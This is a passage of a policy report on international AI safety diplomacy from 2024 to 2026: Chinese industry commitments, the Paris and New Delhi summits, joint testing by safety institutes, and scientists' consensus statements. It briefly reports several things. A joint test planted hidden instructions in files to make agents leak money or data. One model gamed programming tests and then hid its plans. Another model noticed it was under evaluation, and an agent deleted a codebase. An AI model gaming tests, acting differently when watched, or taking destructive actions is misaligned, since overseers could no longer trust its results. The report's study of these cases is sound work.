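- monitor the hardware and software that its systems run on, and prepare for emergencies;
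- tell the public what its models can do, where they fall short and what risks they carry;
- research frontier safety and guard against misuse in high-risk settings;
- take part in international discussions, share good practice and help to educate the public.

The first five promises come from an earlier text that 17 firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, endorsed in December 2024 through an industry alliance that works closely with CAICT. The new version added the promise on international cooperation and extended the one on research to cover misuse. It also removed a reference to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and to embodied AI, such as robots. Concordia AI noted that the revised text does not specify the frontier risks.

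Compared with the commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024, the Chinese framework is weakest on when to withhold a model. Its signatories set baselines that are "realistic" (in the Chinese wording, suited to their practical needs), and unlike the Seoul companies, they do not promise to withhold a model whose risks they cannot control. But Seoul's stricter wording may not have changed much in practice. By October 2025, none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, according to AI Frontiers, and compliance elsewhere was patchy.

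It is unclear who accepted the new text. Concordia AI found five additional signatories on the framework's website, including the phone maker Honor and the telecoms company ZTE, which would bring the total to 22. AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek and other important companies were missing from the second round. Both reports could be right if the website carried over the original 17 names.

### How CAICT checks them

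CAICT is responsible for following up. It asked the original signatories to describe their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reported, and encouraged them to explain how they evaluated risk. By July the website had brief summaries of 43 common practices, but these were fairly generic and gave little idea of what any particular company did. CAICT said it would next use disclosure and testing to put the framework into practice. The text includes no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments.

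CAICT's tests can find real problems. In July 2025 it examined 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and rated two of them high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese, notes that CAICT conceals the models' identities in most of its published results. For example, CAICT reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful answers rose by 200% under attack but did not name the model, so customers and foreign regulators cannot tell from the report which company has the problem.

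CAICT invited companies to register their models for its 2026 tests and offered certificates. Companies have a reason to take part because a good score helps sell a product, but a company that expects a bad score can choose not to register.

### The closed-door dialogue of July 2026

CnAISDA returned to WAIC the following year with an evening meeting on frontier AI and critical infrastructure, held on 18 July 2026 at a convention centre in the West Bund district. The meeting had no known link to the West Bund Dialogue. Three Tsinghua institutes and the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies co-hosted it. More than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India. Science officials from foreign embassies also attended, which makes the meeting closer to track 1.5 than track 2.

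Yao opened with the risks of misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". He argued that countries would build trust through open methods, shared standards and repeatable tests. Xue spoke about assessing national AI capability. Xu Wei of Tsinghua presented work on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "maturity model" for safety capability.

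The participants then discussed how countries might recognise each other's standards. If Britain accepted a Chinese laboratory's test of a model, for instance, British testers would not have to repeat it. Both sides would have to agree on the test and trust the people who ran it. The participants also discussed what safety institutes should do, which CnAISDA had not fully decided for itself.

The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) reports no joint text, shared test or date for another meeting. Despite its title, it also doesn't describe any discussion of power grids, hospitals or other infrastructure. The participants may have agreed on more in private, but they made public only a list of sensible topics and a promise by CnAISDA to continue its research and international exchanges.

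### Britain and China talk directly

British and Chinese officials also talked directly, without going through the association. They held their first dialogue on AI in Beijing on 20 May 2025. Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, led a delegation from the planning agency, the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator. Chris Jones, the British Foreign Office's director for international science and technology, brought officials from the science and trade departments, the Cabinet Office and the embassy.

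Arms control officials led the Chinese side, which they had not done in Geneva a year earlier. Beijing's summary of the meeting gives little evidence that it saw AI more as a security problem, though the choice of officials might suggest this. According to the summary, both sides favoured the "healthy, safe, and orderly development" of AI, help for developing countries under a UN agreement on digital technology, and further exchanges. The British had published no summary when Concordia AI wrote about the talks, so Concordia AI could not confirm whether the two sides had discussed frontier risks.

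Days before the meeting, the Chinese ambassador in London, Zheng Zeguang, called for cooperation on testing AI but warned that "some in the UK" were stretching the idea of national security too far. The dialogue gave officials a direct way to raise such complaints, but it did not visibly produce any tasks for technical experts.

### A channel for safety work or a seat at the table

CnAISDA's design supports the view that it exists mainly to represent China. Its founders launched it abroad, in English, with a mission to speak for China, and gave it no means of testing models. Singer and colleagues thought the government backed it chiefly to take part in international discussions. Even Fu's article announcing the association defended open-source models, a Chinese speciality, against Bengio's warnings about their dangers.

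After visiting WAIC in 2026, the technology analyst Alvin Wang Graylin reported that Chinese developers generally treated safety as a matter of obeying rules, and that regulators still worried mostly about political content. He thought proposals about loss of control would make little progress, but that cooperation against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks had better prospects. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

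His colleague Paul Triolo was more hopeful, arguing in Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that foreigners had been wrong to look for a single Chinese institute, because China was dividing the work among several. Shanghai AI Laboratory was building tools for testing models, while researchers in Beijing were deciding which risks to test for. The laboratory's record partly supports his argument. In July 2025 it published a risk framework with Concordia AI, and the two tested 18 Chinese and foreign models for dangers such as self-replication, deception and help with biological weapons. They used software from the British institute, so British testers could repeat the work fairly easily.

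Testing has continued to expand since then. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that a large state-backed institution added frontier risks and AI agents to its safety benchmark. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that Chinese authorities were building another benchmark in July 2026. The second project's stated concerns were more ordinary, such as data leaks and false answers.

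CnAISDA can therefore introduce foreigners to people who know how to test models, which makes it a more useful contact than its lack of staff would suggest. But it cannot promise access to the models. Triolo found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory could demand an unreleased model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings affected whether regulators approved one. A foreign institute could compare methods with CnAISDA's members, but would still need each company's voluntary cooperation to examine its most advanced systems.

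In March 2025 the United States created a further obstacle for American institutions by putting BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfers. The listing does not forbid scientists to talk, but it makes technical exchanges legally risky and probably discourages them.

So far the representational reading fits the association better, while the hopeful reading fits its members. Foreigners also have other ways to reach Chinese experts. Singapore worked directly with BAAI on attacking models to find their weaknesses. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that Concordia AI, which is not a member of CnAISDA, briefed OpenAI's staff in San Francisco on international cooperation in October 2026.

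## Summits from Paris to New Delhi and the network of safety institutes, 2025–2026

CnAISDA introduced itself to foreigners at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the third in the series that Britain had started at Bletchley Park. The French hosts had dropped "safety" from the title. A year later, India called its New Delhi meeting the AI Impact Summit. The declarations from both summits had far more signatories than those from Bletchley or Seoul but covered the dangers of frontier AI in much less depth. Governments kept working on model testing through the network of safety institutes, which also removed "safety" from its name.

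### Paris puts investment first

More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, including several dozen heads of state, came to Paris on 10 and 11 February. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, President Emmanuel Macron wanted to present AI as an opportunity and attract money to France's AI industry. By the end of the summit, France had announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion.

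Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the final statement, including China and India. They agreed to launch a platform and incubator for AI in the public interest, create a network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs, and do more about AI's environmental impact. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces the text, which covers only civil uses of AI. A short passage praises the safety work at Bletchley and Seoul, but the statement has nothing comparable to the Seoul ministers' descriptions of models that help terrorists or evade human control.

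People who wanted to discuss those dangers did so at the roughly 100 side events held over ten days. Some of these events dealt with loss of control, and Yoshua Bengio spoke about the first full International AI Safety Report, which had come out a week earlier. Many campaigners who had been enthusiastic after Bletchley were very disappointed. The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, urged countries not to sign the statement, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

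### Why Washington and London refused to sign

US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. He argued that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit established companies and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He wanted to work with other countries, but only under international rules that encouraged the technology. CSIS reports that the Americans also disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

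Britain's stated objection was almost the opposite, that the text did too little. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote that the government agreed with much of the declaration but found it unclear on global governance and too weak on national security. The prime minister's office denied any connection with the American refusal, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025).

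Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, was not convinced by the British explanation. He said it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. A statement about civil uses of AI was never likely to cover national security in much detail, and the earlier summits, which Britain had helped to run, had the same limit.

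### The Seoul promises fall due

The Paris summit was also the deadline for the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. Sixteen companies made the promise at first, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute later counted 20, including the chipmaker NVIDIA. CSIS found that many had complied, although none presented its framework at the summit, where the companies promoted new products instead.

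METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, included at least eleven frameworks in its list *Frontier AI Safety Policies* in March 2025. They came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere and Magic, and from two companies outside North America, South Korea's NAVER and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. The list dates from a month after the deadline, so some of the eleven may have missed it.

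The Seoul summit also doesn't account for all of these frameworks, since Anthropic and OpenAI had published their first ones in 2023, before they signed the commitments. The summit more plausibly influenced companies such as G42 and NAVER, which had fewer local competitors setting an example. Even for these companies, a published framework doesn't show that the company kept to its thresholds.

The clearest failure was Zhipu AI, which had still not kept its Seoul promises eight months after the deadline, as AI Frontiers found.

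### New Delhi and the word "impact"

India hosted the fourth summit, the first in the Global South, from 16 February 2026. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, described a gathering of heads of state, technology executives and policymakers that brought a $200 billion boost in investment. The New Delhi Declaration had 88 signatories when the hosts released it, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The official list has since grown to 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. The countries include the United States, Britain, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel.

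In the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), the signatories declare that AI will fulfil its promise only if all of humanity shares the benefits. They organise their plans under seven headings, or "chakras", which include access to computing, training for workers, scientific research and energy efficiency. Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", they recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that allow innovation while promoting the public interest. They also welcome a Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that anyone may use.

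The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear anywhere in the English text. "Voluntary" appears ten times.

| | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main themes | Investment, inclusion, sustainability | Access to AI, skills, economic growth |
| Signatories | 61 | 92 |
| United States | Refused | Signed |
| Britain | Refused | Signed |
| China | Signed | Signed |
| Safety in the text | A short passage praising earlier summits | A short passage on security and trust |

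The Trump administration's acceptance of the Indian text is easy to explain, since the references to voluntary measures, innovation and national sovereignty are close to what Vance had demanded in Paris. Britain's signature is harder to explain. It had refused the Paris statement for avoiding hard questions about national security, but the New Delhi signatories merely noted that understanding AI's "potential security aspects" remained important. Perhaps the British government saw little point in refusing again when the text imposed no commitments and the United States, which had also refused in Paris, was signing.

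Others welcomed the change of subject. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, described it as a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading the benefits of AI around the world.

### Middle powers and incident reports

Safety was still discussed in New Delhi outside the declaration. On 20 February AI Safety Connect, which convenes meetings at each AI summit and at the UN General Assembly, held a public session with ministers from Singapore and Malaysia and senior figures from the OECD and the World Bank. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) contains a transcript.

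No American or Chinese official was on the panel. The moderator, the former American diplomat Eileen Donahoe, asked what "middle powers" could do, meaning countries that do not build frontier models but have some influence over those that do. She suggested they could pool their money and expertise, write new kinds of regulation, and use AI companies' interest in selling to them as leverage.

Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, thought a system for reporting incidents was the most important thing to build, and he described it as growing in stages. Twenty-five organisations in nine countries had already published reports on how they managed risk, under a code of conduct from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023. Next, developers would share information about failures and near misses in a common format. Over time this might become an international centre that would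 pass alerts between governments and AI laboratories and protect companies that reported in good faith from legal or commercial penalties.

The Venice scientists had wanted a similar system in 2024, but one in which states required disclosure. Cormann's version relies on companies to report voluntarily, at least at first. It could teach developers a lot about common accidents, but it might not warn them about a serious failure that a company wanted to hide.

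Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, compared AI standards with aviation rules. After an A380, the largest passenger jet, takes off, the next aircraft has to wait for the turbulence to clear. Officials need research, simulations and tests in different weather to set the waiting time, and airlines have difficulty if each airport sets a different one. She wanted governments to develop practical testing tools within a year, because a company cannot use general frameworks to show that its model is safe.

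Gobind Singh Deo of Malaysia was more concerned with enforcement. He said rules are only "strong on paper" without an agency to apply them. In 2025 Malaysia had chaired ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, and established an ASEAN AI Safety Network. He wanted the network to survive changes of government, and to prepare for the next generation of systems as well as deal with scams and deepfakes.

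The World Bank's Sangbu Kim admitted that poorer countries cannot easily predict new kinds of attack. He thought they had to learn from rich countries and from technology companies that attack their own systems to find weaknesses. This is realistic, but it leaves those countries relying on the companies whose products they might need to check.

Jaan Tallinn, an investor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, focused more on slowing AI development than on standards. He said the leading companies were racing to build AI smarter than themselves and could not stop alone. He argued that the rest of the world, which had more people and economic power than the leading AI countries, could make superintelligence projects illegal, and that nobody could then easily spend billions on one. His institute helped support the session, but Cormann, who was not campaigning for a slowdown, also said that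 governments and companies should "occasionally" slow down or pause to test and audit.

### The institutes change their names

Days after the Paris summit, the British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In December, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

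The institutes launched the network in November 2024 to start "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

By the San Diego meeting, members described their purpose differently. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents rigorous testing mainly as a way to build public trust so that more people and businesses adopt AI. Britain became the network's coordinator, and all ten founding members remained.

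China is still not a member, and the members have announced no plan to admit it. The new focus on measurement might make admission easier, because testers can compare methods without agreeing about values.

### What the joint tests involved

After the 2024 pilot, the members ran two larger joint tests. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the first, which examined whether models' safeguards worked in languages such as Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. A model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language. The testers also looked at the quality of the refusals and at how reliably they could judge the answers.

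*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the next test, which concerned AI agents. Britain led the part on cybersecurity, and Singapore the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. For Singapore's part, the testers assembled 158 tasks in English, half on each risk, and translated them into eight other languages. They gave the tasks to two models, a large closed one and a smaller open-weight one (free for others to download and run).

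Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. In a third group, the danger came from carelessness. For example, a user asked the agent to post several tweets, one of which contained a password. All the tools were simulated, which prevented real damage but made the test less realistic.

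An agent passed a malicious task only by refusing it. Refusing a harmless task counted as a failure, so an agent could not get a good score by refusing everything. Two other AI models judged each attempt, and human annotators then judged it too, to measure how often the AI judges were wrong. The annotators could consult the AI judges' verdicts, which may have made them agree with the AI judges more often.

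Seah and colleagues were more interested in these problems of method than in the models' scores. Even translation was difficult, because the testers had to decide which parts of a tool's code a programmer in each country would normally write in the local language. South Korea and Singapore later ran their own test. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes its 12 routine office tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival.

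The reports on the language and agent tests do not list the United States as a participant. Its absence matters more than any other member's because most of the leading frontier developers are American.

The members met again in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guidance on good practice. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance explains how outside testers should choose benchmarks, make results comparable, keep records and draw out a model's full abilities, since a poorly designed test can make a dangerous model look harmless. It also responds to the members' joint pilot, which had shown that small differences in set-up could change a result. The network has published the guidance, so Chinese testers can use it too. The members plan to work on agents next.

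### Breadth or focus

Critics of the later summits argue that governments lost sight of the worst dangers as the series grew. CSIS noted that consensus was much harder to reach among more than 100 countries, and the declarations became vaguer as the number of signatories rose. But the larger number of countries cannot fully explain the change. The Bletchley signatories included India, Brazil and Kenya, and they still warned of catastrophic harm. In Paris, the French hosts and the American vice president, not poorer countries, pressed for more talk of opportunity.

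The opposing view is that "safety" was defined too narrowly from the beginning. In *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety*, Tewari and Hickok (2026) report on a meeting of campaigners, researchers and officials during the week of the New Delhi summit. Many participants from the Global South saw the urgent harms as those people already suffered, such as discrimination, misinformation and bad advice to farmers and patients. Some feared that governments preoccupied with frontier risks would overlook these harms. They wanted countries to start cooperating on them without waiting for agreement on a definition of safety.

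The New Delhi Declaration does not satisfy either side because it leaves out loss of control as well as discrimination and misinformation. Wider membership allowed more governments to sign, but the text does not include their citizens' complaints.

The joint tests have done more to bring the two agendas together, because a safeguard that fails in Kiswahili is a problem for Kenyans now and a weakness that anyone in the world can exploit. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks for the agent test, and its staff co-wrote the report. Yet *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) found no record of Kenya running the models itself in any of the three joint tests. The institutes that led each test ran the models. The paper argues that a country can contribute languages, data and tasks and still have no power to choose what to test, repeat the work or publish the results on its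 own.

The evidence comes from published reports, which may omit some of what Kenya did. Still, it suggests that the number of countries able to test a model without the leading institutes' help is a more useful measure of breadth than the number of signatures.

The next summit will take place in Switzerland in 2027. After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for the series to end so that governments could concentrate on existing bodies and the United Nations.

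## Scientists' consensus texts from Singapore, Shanghai and London, 2025–2026

About ten weeks after the Paris summit, the Singaporean government brought together more than 100 AI researchers and officials to agree on a list of safety research. Max Tegmark of MIT, who helped plan the meeting, thought Paris had left "a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety" (Davies, 2025, *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*).

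The IDAIS scientists issued statements in Shanghai in July 2025 and in London in April 2026, and Singapore held a second conference in May 2026 that led to a new edition of its list. In 2024 the IDAIS scientists worried mainly about systems that nobody had built yet, but by the London meeting they expected serious AI-enabled cyberattacks within a year.

### Singapore, 2025: a list of research

Participants from 11 countries met on 26 April 2025 and published *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) on 8 May. Its listed contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and of the British, Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean safety institutes. The Chinese contributors came from universities, research institutes and Concordia AI, but none from a big Chinese technology company. Everyone contributed in a personal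 capacity. The meeting was closest to track 1.5, because both officials and private experts took part.

A committee of eight, including Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang, wrote the first draft. They started from the International AI Safety Report and from research plans that companies, academics and the British institute had already published. All the participants commented on the draft, in writing and in person, and it went through several rounds of changes. The aim was to keep the points on which researchers broadly agreed. Song and colleagues do not describe a vote or any other rule for deciding when agreement was broad enough.

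The text covers only technical research on general-purpose AI, which it divides into risk assessment, development and control.

Risk assessment means working out how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. One proposed project is a double-blind test, in which the tester cannot see the model's inner workings and the developer cannot see the questions. This protects the developer's secrets and makes it harder to train a model just to pass the test.

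Development means building a system that does what people want. This is difficult because a model may satisfy its instructions in a way nobody intended. Song and colleagues describe a model that passed programming tests without solving the problems, and wrote "let's hack" as it did so. When its developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to hide them instead.

Control covers what people do once a system is running, such as monitoring it, switching it off, or having a trusted but weaker system check the work of a stronger, untrusted one. The 2025 text also included society's preparations, such as plans for responding to an AI accident.

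Song and colleagues pointed out "areas of mutual interest", where competitors gain by sharing information, as Boeing and Airbus do on aviation safety. They drew on *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), which studies the risks that countries such as the United States and China would take by cooperating on four kinds of safety research. The range of what is safe to share can be narrow. A company that discovers that its model could help criminals has good reason to warn others, but explaining how it drew out the dangerous ability may teach those others to do the same.

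### Shanghai: deception in today's models

IDAIS held its fourth meeting in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. The Safe AI Forum hosted it with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Andrew Yao heads, and Shanghai AI Laboratory. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 32 signatories, 15 of them from Chinese institutions. Geoffrey Hinton and all four founders of the series signed. So did Sam Bowman of Anthropic, Zhu Yibo of the Chinese model developer StepFun, and two people from CAICT, the think tank that follows up on Chinese companies' voluntary safety promises.

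In the 2024 Venice statement, IDAIS scientists expected AI to match or surpass human intelligence "in the coming decades", though many experts thought it would happen sooner. In Shanghai they wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine" their creators' safety measures, and gave several examples. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the statement, saw greater urgency in this change. The change also made the argument easier to check, because researchers can test whether existing models deceive people.

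The signatories made three demands:

- Developers of advanced models should have to provide safety assurance. They would test each model rigorously, have experts attack it to find weaknesses, and monitor it both before and after release.
- The international community should set global red lines for actions that AI must never take. It should be possible to verify that everyone respects them, and an international body would coordinate the standards and checks.
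- Researchers should develop systems that are safe by design, so that developers do not have to add safety afterwards.

Much of this repeats the Beijing and Venice statements, but by then testing a deceptive model had become difficult in practice. The second edition of the Singapore text (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the following year. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 remarked so often on being tested that Apollo could not treat its good behaviour as reliable evidence.

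After their discussions, the scientists presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. Hinton, apparently on his first visit to China, also met Chen Jining, who is Shanghai's party secretary and one of the country's 24 most senior officials, and Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. Official summaries of those meetings mention safety and human control in general terms but do not show whether anyone discussed deception.

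The Safe AI Forum continued to work on how states could verify red lines. CGAIG's *Global AI Governance Workshop* (2026) describes a workshop that the forum organised in March 2026 for nearly twenty specialists at Fudan University in Shanghai. Sabrina Shih, a visiting researcher at the forum, presented three ways for the United States and China to check each other's frontier AI: through oversight, technical proof, or the infrastructure that runs the models. The participants reached "preliminary consensus" on what to do next, but the account gives no details.

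### The International AI Safety Report: evidence without demands

The scientific report that Britain commissioned at Bletchley has a different purpose from the consensus texts. Its second full edition, the latest, appeared on 3 February 2026. More than 100 independent experts, led by Bengio, surveyed what AI could do, what harm it might cause and how well existing safeguards worked. They made no policy recommendations, which they considered outside the report's scope, according to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

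The report also has a different relationship with governments. The states that back it nominate members of its advisory panel, whereas the organisers of IDAIS choose whom to invite. Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, says that over 30 countries back the new edition, while Bengio and colleagues count 29 national governments. The higher figure may include international organisations. Song and colleagues counted 33 governments behind the previous edition, but that figure may also include international organisations, so it is unclear how much support the report lost.

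techUK's *The release of the International AI Safety Report 2026* highlights the finding that OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, was better than 94% of experts at finding mistakes in virology laboratory procedures. Of the best-performing AI tools for biology, 23% had high potential for misuse, and only 3% of the 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards. The report also found that some models could tell a safety test from real use.

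The report leaves governments to decide how to respond. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may waste effort on a danger that never arrives, while one that waits for proof may be unprepared for a danger that does. Ten weeks later, Bengio signed a statement in London that firmly favoured acting early, urging that preparing before dangerous abilities emerge become "the default posture".

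### London: attacks within a year

The Safe AI Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hosted the fifth IDAIS meeting at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. The four founders attended, along with other scientists and governance specialists. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces their statement in Chinese and English.

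The signatories predicted that within a year people with very few resources would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states could previously carry out. Such attacks could shut down hospitals, water supplies or the electricity grid. They thought some damage was now likely because preparations had lagged.

They expected biology to follow the same pattern, but more slowly. AI models already outperformed experts with doctorates on tasks relevant to designing pathogens, and by mid-2025 they could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. The models' safeguards were fragile, and people regularly got around them.

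The signatories asked states to recognise this common threat and commit to preventing it, and gave the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination. Their more specific requests were:

| | Cyberattacks | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Leading AI countries develop their own ability to test models | The same, with stricter oversight for more dangerous models and early access for the authorities |
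| Release | Agreed thresholds trigger tests before release and, where necessary, a delay | Developers of open-weight models filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data |
| Access | Trusted defenders get a model first; developers check the identity of people who use the most capable ones | Only vetted users get the most dangerous abilities and data until defences improve |
| Sharing | Governments and companies exchange signs of attacks, including across borders | Companies exchange good practice on safeguards |
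| Defence | Governments protect critical infrastructure and pay to modernise old software | Governments require checks on orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and invest in detecting and containing outbreaks |

The request for release thresholds goes well beyond the Seoul commitments, under which each company set its own. The scientists in London wanted governments and developers to set the thresholds together and write them into a "legal compact". Delaying a model's release would give defenders time to repair the weaknesses that the model could find. The delay matters most for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall one after people have downloaded it.

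The official Chinese translation differs from the English in a few places. The English request is for states to "commit to prevention efforts", which each could make alone, while the Chinese request is for them to commit to working together. The stakes are trillions of dollars and millions of lives in the English, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese. The difference in figures may be a mistake, and the English does include a call for coordinated action elsewhere. But the main request, if quoted alone, could be understood differently in each language.

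Loss of control was the main subject in Shanghai nine months earlier, but it appears only briefly in the London statement, as one of the later dangers for which the cyberattacks should serve as a warning.

### Singapore, 2026: preparing for failure

The second Singapore conference, on 18 and 19 May 2026, again drew more than 100 participants, this time from 13 countries. The new edition is dated July. Chinese institutions had a larger role. They provided five of the 14 steering committee members, compared with two of eight in 2025, and Concordia AI helped run the secretariat. Staff of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group were among the contributors for the first time, as were two people from CAICT.

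The largest structural change made society's preparations a fourth area of research, called societal resilience. Bengio and colleagues explained that growing numbers of accidents and cases of misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough. If developers cannot stop every criminal from using AI to find weaknesses in software, others need to be able to repair those weaknesses faster. A company that sells synthetic DNA can refuse a suspicious order even if an AI model has already given the customer instructions.

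The new edition also gives more attention to open-weight models, which by its estimate were three to twelve months behind the best closed ones. Another new concern is that developers were increasingly using AI to supervise other AI inside their own companies, and that their staff might then struggle to tell whether this worked.

A companion report gives ten principles for managing AI agents. One is least privilege, giving an agent only the access its task requires. In July 2025 an agent deleted a software company's entire codebase. An agent without permission to delete those files could not have done so. Other principles require that people be able to trace what an agent did and interrupt it. The companion report also compares rules in the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union, although the main text excludes policy research.

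### A filter that competitors could share

Filters for training data are one of the clearest areas of mutual interest in the 2026 edition. Developers train models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web. Before training, a filter can remove documents that explain, for example, how to make a biological weapon, so that the finished model contains less information that could be dangerous.

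Developers more commonly train a model to refuse dangerous questions, but users of an open-weight model can undo those refusals with a little extra training. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, a model trained on filtered data was more than ten times as resistant to learning about biological hazards through such extra training as models with safeguards added later.

If an American company gives its filter to a Chinese competitor, the competitor does not learn how the American model works, and its own model gets no better at programming or mathematics. The American company benefits too, because a terrorist might otherwise download the competitor's model and use it against Americans. Each company can make its own model safer without relying on the other to keep a promise.

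A filter that removes too much could make a model worse at ordinary biology, and one that works well in English may miss the same instructions in Chinese. An attacker might even learn from the filter which information is most dangerous. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* raises a similar concern about tests for weapons-related abilities, which can involve national security secrets. Sharing a finished filter would therefore probably be safer than sharing the dangerous documents used to build it.

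The London signatories also wanted developers to publish their filters. They did not expect filtering to solve the problem for long, but hoped it would slow the spread of dangerous knowledge while researchers worked on something stronger.

### How much agreement there was

Many of the same people wrote these texts, so the texts are not independent confirmations of each other. Six of the eight members of the 2025 Singapore committee had already signed an IDAIS statement. Bengio helped plan both Singapore editions, signed both new IDAIS statements and chaired the report that the Singapore authors drew on.

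Singapore's organisers invited a wider group than IDAIS did, and their text is more open about disagreement. Song and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagreed widely about whether people might lose control of AI in the next several years. Some thought it implausible, some likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm would be so great. The contributors still agreed that researchers should study the question. That is a weaker claim than the IDAIS scientists make, but people with very different expectations can accept it.

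Leaving out policy also made agreement easier. An American company and a Chinese institute can both support better tests without agreeing on who should run them or whether a failed test should block a release. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that not all contributors agreed even on the order of the research priorities, so a government with money for only a few projects would have to choose among them largely by itself.

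The London scientists avoided another dispute by focusing on non-state attackers, whom they defined as people acting without a government's authority. The United States and China can both oppose terrorists and criminals without accusing each other. But the statement contains no proposal to restrain governments that use AI for their own cyberattacks.

### Who acted on the texts

Singapore did the most to follow up its own text. Officials at its media and technology regulator called the first edition a "living document" in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, and the government held the second conference a year later. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, the digital minister (Teo, 2026) welcomed offers of money for the research the participants had prioritised, though she did not name the donors or give a sum. She also announced a scheme to accredit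 independent AI testers. This fits the call for outside audits, but Singapore was promoting AI testing before the Consensus, so it might have created the scheme anyway.

Shanghai AI Laboratory was probably already studying deception before it co-hosted the IDAIS meeting in July 2025, and probably helped to bring the subject to the meeting. It published its risk framework and test results, which covered deception, within days of the meeting, which was hardly enough time to do all that work.

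Two CAICT staff members signed the Shanghai statement. The day after the meeting ended, CAICT released its revised commitments for Chinese companies, which did not mention deception or set any red lines. CAICT had probably settled the wording beforehand, and, as with the Beijing red lines, the signatures did not bind the institution.

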